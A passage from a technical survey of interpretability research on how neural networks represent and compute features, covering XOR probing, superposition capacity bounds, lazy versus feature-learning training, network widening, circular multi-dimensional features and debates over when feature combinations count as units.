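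The result was puzzling because it seemed to imply that linear probes shouldn't generalise. Suppose someone trains a probe for a on data in which b is always 0, so that a and a XOR b are identical. If the model represents both equally strongly, the probe will rely on them equally. When b is 1, a XOR b is the opposite of a, so the two contributions cancel and accuracy drops to 50%. Yet a probe for truth trained on the "Alice" statements worked well on the "Bob" statements, although probes transferred less well from plain statements to negated ones. Probes may generalise partly because the model represents XORs more weakly than the features they combine. "Not" and "Alice" appeared along the first and third main axes of variation in the activations, while their XOR became visible only from about the sixth.

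The researcher and the people who commented on the results proposed several explanations:

- The model computes many useful features, and some of them happen to correlate with combinations of a and b. A probe can add up these weak signals. The researcher thought this the most likely explanation but was surprised that it could produce nearly perfect accuracy.
- The model computes each feature slightly differently when the other is present. For example, an attention head that helps to detect both has to divide its attention between them.
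- Early layers compute many combinations before later layers have established which ones the text requires.
- Some XORs are useful. Combining a property with "not" is a natural step in handling negation, though this can't explain "true XOR banana".

The second explanation requires only a small interaction between a and b. Suppose the vector for a changes slightly, by −δu, whenever b is also present, where u is a direction independent of the vectors for a and b. Then h contains −δ·AND along u, and a probe can recover XOR by multiplying that component by 2/δ, which is 40 if δ is 0.05. XOR would then be readable in clean data but faint, as the researcher found.

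Attempts to repeat the result had mixed success. One commenter, who had low confidence in their result, tried "Alice XOR positive review" on a different model and got above 90% for each property but at most 75% for the XOR, which is the accuracy of predicting "or" instead. In Pythia-70M, a much smaller language model, others found XOR accuracy above 75% only in the last layer and at training step 16,000. Another commenter passed random vectors through ten random ReLU layers and could read XORs only when the input contained many copies of each feature. The commenter noted that transformers often have this redundancy.

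### Readable functions that nothing uses

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) later showed that a random layer can make such combinations readable. It considers a layer of ReLU units with random weights and many yes-or-no inputs, only a few of which are active at once. One can read the AND of two inputs by adding the outputs of the units in which the two inputs' weights have the same sign and subtracting the outputs of the units in which the signs differ. If at most one of the two inputs is active, the two groups have the same average output and the result is close to zero. If both are active, their weights reinforce each other in the first group and partly cancel in the second, so the result is positive. With enough units, this procedure reads every pairwise AND to within any chosen error, even though the layer is untrained.

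Hänni and colleagues prove that a combination can be readable by accident, and suggest that this could explain the XOR results. The shuffled-weight control seems to count against that explanation, but the two may be compatible. Their readout uses the layer's exact weights and a clean set of inputs, while a probe has to find its readout from a few thousand noisy examples. Still, the theorem doesn't establish that the XORs in LLaMA-2-13B were readable by accident.

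Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained small networks to output the ANDs of all 4,950 pairs of 100 inputs, with three inputs active at a time and usually 1,000 hidden units. Nearly every unit gave every input one of two weights, such as 0.1 and −0.25, in no discernible pattern. Each AND was spread over all the units, and different output weights could compute XOR or any other function of two inputs from the same units. When Newgas froze the first layer at random values and trained only the output weights, they formed a similar pattern. Training the first layer reduced the loss, but only by a constant factor.

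Newgas also offers a reason why probes generalise even though XORs are readable. In these networks, reading an XOR takes larger weights than reading a plain feature, about 2.4 times as large in the worked example. Probe training usually penalises large weights, so a probe that could use either direction will rely mostly on the plain feature.

None of this shows whether the model uses what a probe reads. Many works make this point, including the review *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024), which describes probing as fundamentally correlational. One precaution is to train the same kind of probe on a control task with arbitrary labels. The gap between the two accuracies, called selectivity, helps to separate what the activations contain from what the probe has memorised. Selectivity wouldn't settle the XOR case, because XOR really is readable from (a, b, AND). We would still need to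 know whether a later unit has weights like (1, 1, −2), and whether disturbing that unit changes the model's output. Until someone finds such a unit, the probe gives no evidence that the network uses XOR as a feature.

### Why computing costs more than storing

A layer can store exponentially many features relative to its width, as described in the previous section. Computing new features takes more resources, because the network needs weights that specify what to compute.

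Hänni and colleagues compute the ANDs of all pairs of inputs by sharing units between pairs. The simpler method, one unit per pair, would take 499,500 units for 1,000 inputs. In their construction, each unit reads a random subset of the inputs with weight 1 and has a bias of −1, so it responds when at least two inputs in its subset are active. To read the AND of a particular pair, we average the outputs of all the units whose subsets contain both inputs.

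Suppose 10,000 units each read a random tenth of the 1,000 inputs. About 100 units read both inputs in any given pair. If three inputs are active, including the pair, the average output of those 100 units is about 1.1. The extra 0.1 comes from units that also read the third input. If only one member of the pair is active, along with two other inputs, the average is about 0.2. If all three active inputs are outside the pair, it is about 0.03. A threshold of one half therefore typically identifies whether both inputs in the pair are active, so 10,000 units can replace the 499,500 needed to give each pair its own unit. This depends on sparsity, because most units would respond all the time if many inputs were active at once.

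Hänni and colleagues state in their abstract that the computation takes about m^(2/3) units for m inputs, ignoring logarithmic factors, even when the inputs are themselves in superposition. This figure comes from their theorem about deep networks, which alternate layers that compute with layers that clean up accumulated errors. Their single-layer theorem needs only about √m units. The logarithmic factors are large in practice. Shi and colleagues point out that one of them, log₂⁸ m, is about 25 billion for a million inputs. The results describe how the number of units grows with m and don't provide a usable design.

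*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) gives a limit in the other direction. It derives a minimum size for a network that can compute any chosen list of m′ ANDs when its weights are set suitably. Different lists require different weights, and m′ pairs can be listed in m′! orders, so the weights must contain at least log₂(m′!) bits, which is roughly m′ log₂ m′. For a million ANDs, this is about 18.5 million bits, enough to fill a 4,300-by-4,300 matrix at one bit per weight. A network with a fixed number of n-by-n weight matrices has on the order of n² weights, so n must be at least of order √(m′ log m′). A more careful argument gives the same bound when the network may make some errors. Adler and Shavit also construct a network that needs only slightly more units than this.

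Equivalently, the bound means that n units can compute at most on the order of n²/log n features. The construction for all pairs can use fewer units without contradicting the bound, because there is only one list of all pairs and the weights don't have to specify which list to compute. Shi and colleagues note that a single specialised function can need far fewer units than the bound. But a network that has to be able to learn whatever its data require is likely to run out of weights long before it runs out of directions.

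Detecting combinations also requires more room in the activation space than reading the features themselves. *Two Geometries of Computation in Superposition* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, October 2026) calculates how much more for random feature directions. In its model, m features share a space, k randomly chosen features are active, and every pair of features has its own unit. The unit adds the readings of its two features, so without interference its total would be 0, 1 or 2, and a threshold of 3/2 detects when both are active (AND). When m is extremely large compared with k, the space needs a width of about 8k log m for every unit to be right with high probability. Choosing the best threshold instead of 3/2 reduces this to 2k log m.

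If the expected number of errors must go to zero, the two figures double to 16k log m and 4k log m. They double because units share readings, so one unusually large reading can make a huge number of units fail together. These rare failures account for most of the expected number of errors. In one simulated setting, every unit was right in all 4,096 trials, yet the expected number of errors was about 2.8 × 10¹⁹.

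When m = k⁴, reading every feature correctly takes about 18k log k dimensions, and computing every AND directly takes about 50k log k. Computing an AND takes more because the unit has to separate the two weakest active readings from the strongest active reading combined with the strongest false one, which leaves less margin than separating one active feature from one inactive feature. A network could compute the ANDs with about 18k log k dimensions by reading the features first and combining the cleaned-up results in another layer. If the units have to be right for every possible set of active features, the number of dimensions needed grows with k² log m, as it did for storage. Li and colleagues assume random directions, so their results don't show how many dimensions trained directions need.

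Whether a network learns shared detectors depends on the training objective. Shi and colleagues review a series of experiments in which a network with 50 hidden units had to apply a ReLU to each of 100 inputs. The first network did better than one that handles 50 inputs perfectly and ignores the rest, so it seemed to compute more functions than it had units. A follow-up traced this advantage to an unintended mixing of the inputs in the training target, and it disappeared when the mixing was removed. With a clean target and the usual squared error, the network handled half the inputs and ignored the others. When the experimenters instead raised the errors to the fourth power, which penalizes large errors more heavily, the network shared its units, with each input using 5 to 7 units and each unit serving 10 to 12 inputs.

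### New detectors and new directions in a weight update

The smallest change to a weight matrix that affects a whole pattern of activity is a rank-one update, which adds the outer product of a write vector w and a read vector r. If the matrix is W and its input is x, then

(W + wrᵀ)x = Wx + (r·x)w.

The update takes the dot product of x with r and adds that multiple of w to the output. When a network trains on a single input vector, gradient descent changes each matrix in this way, with r proportional to the matrix's input. LoRA, a popular fine-tuning method, restricts the total change to a matrix to the sum of a few such updates.

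To see what a rank-one update can create, suppose the layer that writes h has three hidden units. The first computes a and writes it along (1, 0, 0). The second computes b and writes it along (0, 1, 0). The third has no input weights and a bias of −1, so it is always off. Its output vector is (1, 0, 0), the same as red's. Before the update, h = (a, b, 0).

A rank-one update to the input weight matrix, with r = (1, 1) and w = (0, 0, 1), gives the third unit a weight of 1 on both a and b. The unit then computes ReLU(a + b − 1), which is AND, and the layer writes h = (a + AND, b, 0). The network has a new detector but no new direction, because the detector's output goes along red's existing direction. No affine readout recovers either AND or XOR exactly, since h still varies in only two coordinates. A probe can therefore miss a function that a unit computes, and it can also find one that no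 unit computes.

Another update changes the matrix of output vectors instead. It adds the first unit's output along (0, 0, 1), so h = (a, b, a). This update creates a new direction but does not add a detector.

Both changes have rank one, so you can't tell from an update's rank which kind of change it made. Gradient descent also couldn't have made the change in the first example from this starting point, because a ReLU unit that is off on every input has a gradient of zero, so training never changes its input weights. In practice, training makes new detectors by adjusting units that already respond to some inputs.

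### Training that leaves the detectors almost unchanged

Under some conditions, training can change a network's output as much as needed while barely changing any hidden unit. Researchers call this lazy or kernel-regime training, and contrast it with feature learning, in which training substantially changes the functions that the hidden units compute.

A network with one hidden layer of N units shows how this can happen. Suppose its output is

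f(x) = (1/√N) Σᵢ cᵢ ReLU(wᵢ·x),

where the weights start out random and of ordinary size. The factor 1/√N keeps the output at an ordinary size too, because N terms with random signs add up to about √N. Now suppose training has to change the output on some input by 1. If it shifts every term by δ in the helpful direction, the shifts don't cancel, and the output changes by Nδ/√N = √N·δ. Each term therefore needs to shift by only 1/√N. With 10,000 units, that is 0.01. As N grows, the change in each unit goes to zero while the output still changes by 1.

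When the parameters θ stay so close to their starting values θ₀, a first-order approximation describes the network well:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)·(θ − θ₀).

The random starting weights θ₀ determine the gradient ∇f(x; θ₀), which is a long list of functions of x. Training only sets the coefficient on each function. The inner product ∇f(x; θ₀)·∇f(x′; θ₀), called the neural tangent kernel, determines how much a training step on x′ changes the output on x. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the usual proof as a bootstrap: a stable kernel implies that the weights move little, and small movement in a wide network keeps the kernel stable. *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) concludes that the network doesn't learn features at all in the limit of infinite width.

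A lazy network can still learn XOR. Its random units already make XOR readable, as in Hänni and colleagues' random layer, so training only has to find the right output weights. The output then computes a function it didn't compute before, though what each hidden unit detects barely changes. The network has gained a new detector only if the output unit counts as one.

There is also some disagreement about the hidden layer. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) accepts that individual units return to their initial behaviour as width grows, but argues that features defined in another way still change during training. The calculation above makes this plausible. If each of N units changes by 1/√N in a coordinated pattern, the activation vector moves a distance of 1, and a probe along the right direction can read the change. A lazy network can therefore gain a newly readable direction even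 if no single unit changes noticeably.

Lazy training also depends on how the network's output is scaled, not just on width. If the factor in front of the sum is 1/N instead of 1/√N, each term has to shift by about 1 to change the output by 1, however many units there are, so the hidden units change substantially even in a very wide network. The theorem that features stay fixed applies to particular ways of scaling a network as it grows. A finite network may be close to either extreme, with features that barely change or features that change substantially.

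### Which regime describes fine-tuning?

A pretrained language model starts fine-tuning with useful detectors in place, so training might only need to reweight them. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig et al., 2026) concludes that fine-tuning isn't automatically lazy, and cites earlier work in which the first-order approximation matched some fine-tuning runs and failed on others. The paper shows that fine-tuning can be made lazy by adding a penalty, (λ/2)|θ − θ₀|², for moving away from the pretrained weights, though this doesn't establish that fine-tuning is usually lazy. Without the penalty, the paper's bound on how far the weights can move grows in proportion to training time. With it, the bound levels off, and the fine-tuned model stays closer to its linear approximation. A very large penalty keeps the weights so close to their starting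 values that performance can suffer.

Stronger evidence for lazy training comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks a model's answers and training reinforces the correct ones. In *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) compared language models trained this way with first-order approximations around their starting weights. The approximations often matched the trained models well, and the models' internal representations drifted very little. This suggests that the training mostly makes better use of detectors the base model already has. The result doesn't rule out new detectors, since a small overall drift could include a large change in a few units.

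Nguyen and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment in which they controlled the earlier training. They pretrained networks to recognise handwritten digits, with some digits much more common than others, and then continued with reinforcement learning. The more uneven the pretraining data, the longer the networks took to learn the rare digits and the fewer parameters changed. Training on the rare digits helped at first, but continuing for too long made the networks forget the common ones.

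Nguyen and colleagues found a similar pattern in language models. Training on a mixture of easy and hard problems mostly improved performance on the easy ones. Hard problems produced smaller gains but did the most to extend the range of problems a model could solve and to change its representations. They infer that long training on unfamiliar problems can gradually take a model out of the lazy regime. If they are right, whether fine-tuning produces new detectors depends largely on how well the existing ones already handle the task.

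## Does a new feature need a new activation dimension?

Training can add directions and detectors to a layer of width d, but the layer still has d activation dimensions, because training changes its weights without changing its width. If "new feature primitive" means "new activation dimension", then by definition a fixed activation space can't gain one.

A layer with d dimensions can support exact linear readings of at most d features that can each occur alone. Suppose it stores m such features, and a probe vector reads each one exactly. The table of inner products between probe vectors and representation vectors must then have ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so its m rows are linearly independent. Vectors with d coordinates can't produce a table with more than d linearly independent rows, so m can't exceed d. This limit disappears if the readings may be nonlinear or slightly wrong,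 as the capacity bounds above show.

### Two features in one dimension

The smallest example of sharing is the earlier one, h = f₁ − f₂, in which ReLU(h) reads one on-off feature and ReLU(−h) reads the other. Shi and colleagues calculate how well this works when each feature is active with probability p, independently of the other. The reading of f₁ is wrong only when both are active, so its mean squared error is p². The variance of f₁ is p(1 − p), so the share of variance that the reading explains is

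1 − p²/(p(1 − p)) = 1 − p/(1 − p).

This is 89% when p is 0.1 and 99% when p is 0.01.

The best linear estimate of f₁ from h explains a share of f₁'s variance equal to the squared correlation between f₁ and h. If each feature has variance v, then h has variance 2v, and its covariance with f₁ is v. The squared correlation is therefore v²/(v·2v) = 1/2, whatever the value of p. So a poor linear probe score doesn't show that a feature is missing.

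Sharing is again worthwhile only for sparse features. If features are on-off and p is below 1/3, sharing beats dropping f₂ and guessing its average.

Three features can share two dimensions if their representation vectors point 120° apart. When one feature is active alone, the readings of the other two are negative, and a ReLU removes them. When two are active with value 1, each has a reading of 1/2. When all three are active with equal values, their vectors cancel, and no decoder can distinguish this input from one with no active features.

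One way to count dimensions per feature is the feature capacity,

Cᵢ = |wᵢ|⁴ / Σⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ)²,

where wᵢ is the representation vector of feature i and the sum includes i itself. A feature that overlaps with no other has a capacity of 1. Each feature has 1/2 in the one-dimensional example, 2/3 in the three-way arrangement and 2/5 in the pentagon that Elhage and colleagues found. The capacities in a layer never add up to more than d. Training can't increase this total, but it can divide it among more features.

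### One feature in two dimensions

A feature can also need more than one dimension. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, allow a feature's value to be a short list of numbers instead of a single number. They call such a feature reducible if we can rotate and shift its coordinates so that it splits into two parts, a and b, in one of two ways:

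- The parts are statistically independent. The latitude and longitude of a place might be an example.
- The feature is a mixture of two kinds of input that don't overlap, and b is always zero for one kind. An example is the breed of a dog, with a separate coordinate for each breed.

A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift splits it in either way. This is close to Bereska and Gavves's definition of a fundamental feature, but it applies to lists of numbers.

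Points spread around a circle are irreducible because their two coordinates aren't independent (the first restricts the second to at most two values) and no straight line contains a substantial share of the points. Engels and colleagues found such circles by grouping sparse autoencoder latents with similar directions. In GPT-2, the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century were each arranged in order around a circle.

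Real activations fit the definition only approximately, so Engels and colleagues measured how reducible they were. For weekdays in GPT-2, the two coordinates shared at least 0.95 bits of information under every rotation. But a thin band around one line contained 48% of the points, so the circle was far from perfectly irreducible. The three circles still ranked among the 28 least reducible of 1,000 groups.

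To test whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions, while Llama 3 8B correctly answered 29 and 143. They then took the activations at the word for the starting day or month and trained a linear probe to find its position on a circle. They moved that position to a different day or month and replaced everything outside the plane of the circle with its average. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole layer's activations did. When they tried positions on and off the circle in Mistral, the answer changed with the position's angle around the circle.

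These interventions are good evidence that the plane works as a unit in the two larger models. GPT-2 has the circles too, but it answered only 8 of the 49 weekday questions correctly, about as many as guessing would get, so a circle can exist without supporting this calculation. Engels and colleagues found few other multi-dimensional features they could interpret. They don't know whether such features are rare or their method misses them.

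The weekday circle also shows that the number of features depends on what we take as basic. We can count the day of the week as one feature that uses two dimensions, or count "Monday", "Tuesday" and the others as seven on-off features that share those two dimensions.

### Available and used dimensions

The number of dimensions in which a layer's activations vary is their rank, which can be smaller than the layer's width. The example layer h = (a, b, 0) has width three but rank two. Training can raise or lower the rank without changing the width. For example, changing the layer to h = (a, b, AND) raises the rank to three.

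Rank is a poor way to count features, though. A change to h = (a, b, a) starts using a new direction, but the activations still vary in only two dimensions. A change to h = (a + AND, b, 0) adds a detector but also leaves the rank at two. In a layer with heavy superposition, the rank may already equal d, so no new feature could raise it.

Noise gives almost every dimension a little variance, so researchers often use the effective rank. They find the variance λᵢ along each main axis of variation, divide it by the total to get a share pᵢ, and calculate exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ). If two axes each have half the variance, the effective rank is 2. If one has 90% and the other 10%, it is about 1.4.

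Lillo and Cheney (2026), in *On the Stability of Growth in Structural Plasticity*, measured this for image classifiers with 64 coordinates at the same place. Some trained with all their units. Others started with few active units and gradually added more, or started with all of them and gradually lost some, until half of the units open to change were active. The table gives the effective rank as a share of its maximum and the accuracy of a linear classifier trained on the 64 coordinates.

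| Network | Effective rank | Linear classifier accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All units throughout | 0.588 | 55.1% |
| Growth in the final classifier only | 0.516 | 57.0% |
| Growth in all the main stages | 0.405 | 45.4% |
| Pruning in all the main stages | 0.528 | 50.5% |

The first network used the equivalent of about 38 dimensions and the third about 26. But the second used fewer dimensions than the first and had more accurate linear readings, so using more dimensions doesn't necessarily mean more useful features.

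### How networks grow

Some training methods do add coordinates. Scott Fahlman and Christian Lebiere's cascade-correlation algorithm (1990) adds one hidden unit at a time:

1. Start with no hidden units, and train weights from the inputs directly to the outputs.
2. When the error stops falling, train several candidate units that don't yet affect the output. Each receives the inputs and the outputs of all earlier hidden units. Training adjusts a candidate's incoming weights to make its output covary as strongly as possible, positively or negatively, with the network's remaining errors.
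3. Install the best candidate and freeze its incoming weights.
4. Retrain the output weights, and repeat from step 2 if the error is still too high.

XOR shows why this works. The best affine readout of a and b always returns 1/2, which is too high by 1/2 when neither or both are present and too low by 1/2 when exactly one is. A candidate that repeats a has zero covariance with these errors, while one that computes AND has nonzero covariance. Once the algorithm adds the AND candidate, the output weights can form a + b − 2·AND. The network gains a coordinate and a detector in the same step.

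Function-preserving widening can add coordinates to a layer without adding dimensions to the space its activations use. *Preservation Is Not Enough for Width Growth* (2026) traces the practice to Net2Net (2016), the unit-splitting method described earlier. Suppose a layer has h = (a, b, AND) and a later unit reads AND with weight −2. Splitting the AND unit gives h = (a, b, AND, AND), and two weights of −1 replace the −2. The layer now has four coordinates, but its activations still use only three dimensions.

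Ordinary training can't separate exact copies of a unit. Gradient descent changes a unit's incoming weights in proportion to its outgoing weights, and its outgoing weights in proportion to its output. Exact copies have the same outgoing weights and output, so they receive identical updates. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) call this a symmetry lock in *SPARKLING*.

Adding noise is one way to break the lock. Yu and colleagues instead treated the copies differently during training. Modern optimisers keep running averages of past gradients, and the experimenters kept these for the original weights but reset them to zero for the copies. They also temporarily raised the learning rate for the new weights. They tested the method on a language model with 2.5 billion parameters, doubling its main width from 1,024 to 2,048 halfway through training on 200 billion tokens:

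| Model | Final loss | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|---|
| Width 1,024 throughout | 2.367 | 57.26 |
| Widened by plain copying | 2.308 | 59.25 |
| Widened with the copies treated differently | 2.293 | 61.13 |
| Width 2,048 throughout | 2.280 | 60.46 |

The third model needed 25% less computation than the fourth. The second model also beat the first by a wide margin. If the second model's copies had stayed fully locked together, it could have computed only functions that the narrow model could compute, so the copies probably separated somewhat even without help. Widening may also have improved training in other ways.

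*Architecture Before the Formula* (2026) describes another neutral way to widen a hidden layer. The new units can compute anything, but their outgoing weights start at zero. The new coordinates may therefore carry new information from the start, but later layers don't use it at first. When a unit is copied instead, later layers use the new coordinate even though it contains nothing new.

### What extra width buys

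More coordinates usually come with more weights, so it is hard to tell which helps. Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*, kept the number of nonzero weights constant. Their simplest task had 32 yes-or-no inputs in eight groups of four, and the network had to detect whether every input in at least one group was on. With eight hidden units, it was right 78.7% of the time.

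The experimenters then split each unit into two, gave each new unit half of the original's inputs, and trained further. Accuracy rose to 99.4% when they kept the inputs from each group together, and to 88.7% when they split the inputs at random. Splitting helps because a unit that receives inputs from two groups can fail to distinguish them. If each new unit receives a random half of the inputs, all eight inputs from two groups rarely reach the same unit. Kong and colleagues estimate that the expected number of such cases falls by a factor of about 128.

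The method also helped on real images, especially when the network had few hidden units, sometimes doubling accuracy. For a classifier with 100 categories and 32 hidden units, splitting each unit into four gave the same accuracy as a network with 1.2 times as many nonzero weights. Kong and colleagues tested networks with the same numbers of units and weights in which the new units shared inputs. These generally did worse, so the gain depended on separating the detectors' inputs as well as on adding coordinates.

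Added units also need time to become useful. In Lillo and Cheney's experiments, new units were about as active as old ones but received much weaker gradients, so they had less opportunity to learn. In one set of experiments, networks that grew to half the available units still reached 54.3% accuracy, compared with 50.2% for pruned networks and 49.7% for networks that used all the units throughout. When retrained from reset weights, the final grown and pruned networks did equally well, so the advantage came from the process of growing rather than the resulting architecture.

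Growth had mixed effects when the data changed. Lillo and Cheney shuffled the labels of the 100 categories and trained their networks for another 2,400 steps. When growth was limited to the final classifier, the grown network led after 500 steps, with about 25% accuracy against 19% for the full network and 16% for the pruned one, but all three finished near 51%. When growth or pruning was applied to all the main stages, the grown network finished at 41.9%, the pruned one at 46.2% and the full one at 51.3%. In tests where the data changed repeatedly, pruning was generally more reliable than growth.

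Some recent transformers widen the residual stream. In a plain transformer, this adds computation to every layer, because each layer computes on the whole stream. Hyper-connections avoid this by keeping several parallel streams. *Residual-Stream Burden Shapes Representation Learning in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) explains that S streams of width C give the model S × C coordinates of storage, but that each layer combines them into one vector of width C before computing.

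*On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (Qwen Team, 2026) tested this on language models with 25 billion parameters. Moving from one stream to four, with fixed rules for reading and writing, reduced the loss from 1.617 to 1.596 and raised the average benchmark score from 50.91 to 52.49. Letting the rules depend on the input reduced the loss by only another 0.002 but raised the score to 54.47. In the final design, three streams carried information over shorter distances, while the fourth preserved early attention outputs across many layers, so part of the extra width was used to keep old information available.

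Adding still more streams helps less. *xHC* (2026) reports that going from 4 to 16 streams reduced the loss by only 0.006 and required 32% more computation. It attributes this to each layer writing scaled copies of a single output vector to all the streams, so the extra coordinates receive little new information. When layers also wrote output vectors built from neighbouring tokens, and updated only four streams at a time, the same expansion reduced the loss by 0.012 with 4% more computation. *GHC* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also found that richer ways of reading from and writing to the streams made wider streams more useful.

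Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *Ablate and Rescue*, found direct evidence of redundancy in a 781-million-parameter model with four streams. They set two streams to zero, restored one, and measured how much of the damage to the model's predictions this repaired. The average was between 58% and 84%, depending on the pair. They found no pair in which the model needed both streams. Extra coordinates can thus improve a model while partly duplicating one another. None of these experiments on wider streams counted new features.

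### Does escaping a fixed hypothesis space require growth?

A different argument for growth comes from the study of learning. Quartz and Sejnowski (1997), in *The neural basis of cognitive development*, defended neural constructivism, the view that experience guides the growth of the brain's circuits and so increases what the brain can represent. A network with a fixed architecture has a fixed hypothesis space, the set of functions it can choose from. A small space probably doesn't contain the right function, while a large one requires a huge number of examples to rule out the wrong ones. A fixed learner therefore has to start with a space that suits its task, and nativists conclude that much of the mind's structure must be innate. Quartz and Sejnowski replied that a learner can start small and add structure where its errors require it.

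They relied on several mathematical results. Halbert White had shown that a network can learn essentially any mapping if it adds units at the right rate as data arrive. Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest had shown that finding the right weights for a fixed network is computationally intractable in the worst case, even with only three units. They had also shown that the problem becomes feasible if the network can add units. Eric Baum had shown that networks that can add structure can efficiently learn anything that any efficient algorithm can learn.

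These results support an advantage for growth. A fixed network of finite size can't represent every function, while a network that can keep growing has no such permanent limit. But the results don't rule out a fixed network learning a new feature. A network with one spare unit can begin to compute AND without growing, because AND was already in its hypothesis space. And if a growing network stops at N units, a fixed network with the same final architecture could have computed the same function. Growth may make that function easier to find, but in Yu and colleagues' experiment the model that was wide from the start reached a slightly lower loss than the one that grew.

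The argument also depends more on new computable functions than on new dimensions. Adding coordinates isn't enough, because extra units add no functions if a hidden layer has no nonlinearity and is already as wide as its input. The space that stores a feature doesn't have to widen either. Designers can add layers, or add hidden units to existing layers, without widening the residual stream. Each new hidden unit adds a coordinate to its own layer, but its output can go into the same residual stream. OpenAI's two models have the same residual width, although one has more than five times as many parameters as the other.

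Quartz and Sejnowski's own biological evidence fits this interpretation. They emphasised the growth of dendrites, the branches through which a neuron receives its inputs. In the human frontal cortex, for example, dendrites grow to more than 30 times their length at birth. If each neuron's activity counts as one coordinate, longer dendrites add no dimensions, but they can still let the neuron compute new functions of its inputs.

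In a commentary published with the article, the anthropologist Robert Barton criticised a different step, the conclusion about innateness, without disputing the mathematics. He accepted that experience might help to build the cortex but denied that this rules out innate specialised modules, because such modules could develop and evolve together with the structures that supply their inputs.

A more direct objection is that the growth rule is fixed. It determines which networks the learner could ever build, and the functions of those networks form one larger, fixed hypothesis space. Quartz and Sejnowski could accept this, since they say that every learner has built-in assumptions. A growing network is then limited by its growth rule but not by its current architecture. This distinction also matters for Jerry Fodor's argument that learning can't produce new basic concepts.

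## When does a combination of old features become a unit of its own?

The layer with h = (a, b, 0) produces the vector (1, 1, 0) for every red triangle. This takes no new direction, detector or dimension, and anyone who inspects the activations can already tell that the input is a red triangle. If the network later acquires "red triangle" as a unit, it must gain something more than this vector. Three plausible tests are whether the two parts never vary independently, whether a later circuit uses the pair as a single input, and whether naming the pair separately shortens the description of the activations. These tests can disagree, so two people can agree on the facts about a network and still dispute whether it has a new compositional unit.

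### Three candidate tests

The first test, Bereska and Gavves's definition of a fundamental feature, describes the data better than it describes the network. If colour and shape never vary separately in the training data, "red triangle" counts as one feature. But the network may still detect red from colours and triangles from edges. If it does, the first red circle it receives will produce (1, 0, 0), which shows that it already had two features. The test also rejects some combinations that most people would call units, such as "break a leg", which has its own meaning even though "break" and "leg" also occur separately.

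The second test looks at what later layers do. Let F(a, b) be the response of a later unit, and define the interaction between a and b as

I = F(1, 1) − F(1, 0) − F(0, 1) + F(0, 0).

A unit that only adds a and b has an interaction of 0. A unit that computes AND has an interaction of 1, so it treats the pair differently from its parts. But this test is easy to pass. In the networks that Newgas trained, nearly every unit read all 100 inputs, so a single unit could have nonzero interactions for a large share of the 4,950 pairs. It would be strange to call each of those pairs a unit of its own. Whether a pair counts also depends on which later unit we examine, since one may respond only to red triangles and another to anything red.

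The third test is whether giving the combination its own dictionary entry saves space. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with one entry per colour and one per shape has six entries and uses two for each object, while a dictionary with one entry per combination has nine and uses only one. SAE training penalises active entries, so it pushes a large SAE towards learning "blue square" even if colour and shape are independent and the network does nothing special with blue squares.

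However, the number of active entries is a poor measure of length. If all nine combinations are equally common, specifying one takes log₂ 9, or about 3.17, bits. Specifying a colour and then a shape takes log₂ 3 + log₂ 3 bits, which is the same amount. Combined entries save bits only if colour and shape depend on each other. Suppose half of all objects are red triangles and the other eight combinations are equally common. The best separate codes for colour and shape then take an average of 2.66 bits per object, while the best joint code takes 2.50. So this test, like the first, can give a different result when the data change, even if the network stays the same.

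### The elephant dispute

Interpretability researchers have argued at length about a case that divides these tests. One of them described a hypothetical model that stores many animals in a space of fifty dimensions. The space also has a direction for each of fifty attributes, such as "grey", "big" and "furry", and an elephant's vector is a weighted sum of all fifty:

e = c₁u₁ + c₂u₂ + … + c₅₀u₅₀.

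If e has length one and the attribute directions are perpendicular, a typical weight is about 1/√50, or 0.14. Some later circuits read single attributes, and others respond to whole animals, for example to retrieve facts about elephants. The researcher concluded that the features a model computes with don't have to form a dictionary for its activations.

If such a dictionary lists only the attributes, a circuit that responds to elephants looks like an arbitrary formula with fifty terms. If it lists only the animals, a circuit that reads "furry" looks just as arbitrary, because every animal affects it to some degree. Listing both doesn't help either. Rebuilding e from the elephant entry and the fifty attribute entries together counts the vector twice. Using the elephant entry alone gives "furry" a value of zero, although the circuit that reads "furry" receives about 0.14.

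Critics replied that the attributes are the basic units and an elephant is only a set of attributes that often occur together. The model can't represent an elephant without also representing its attributes. It also can't distinguish an elephant from a rabbit if both have exactly the same attributes.

The researcher accepted that an elephant's representation includes its attributes but thought the model was more flexible than the critics implied. It can represent a rabbit with a few extra attributes by adding their vectors to the rabbit's. Circuits that store facts about rabbits will still respond, and a circuit that reads "cute" will receive 1 plus whatever rabbits normally contribute. A cute rabbit is therefore slightly cuter than "cute" alone, which the researcher found unsurprising. The model can't replace all of a rabbit's attribute values with arbitrary ones, but a model with unrelated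 random directions also can't add arbitrarily many attributes to an animal, because interference limits how many features can be active at once.

Another critic argued that after fine-tuning, the model's old and new circuits would have no common element that stands for "elephant". Suppose the model learns which animals' names score highly in Scrabble, and stores this as a new attribute along a direction s. An old circuit, such as one for the fact that elephants are afraid of mice, still checks for the original elephant vector e. A new circuit checks for e + γs, where γ is the weight of the new attribute. In a more ordinary model, part of the elephant vector would remain after we subtracted every known attribute, and both circuits would refer to that remainder.

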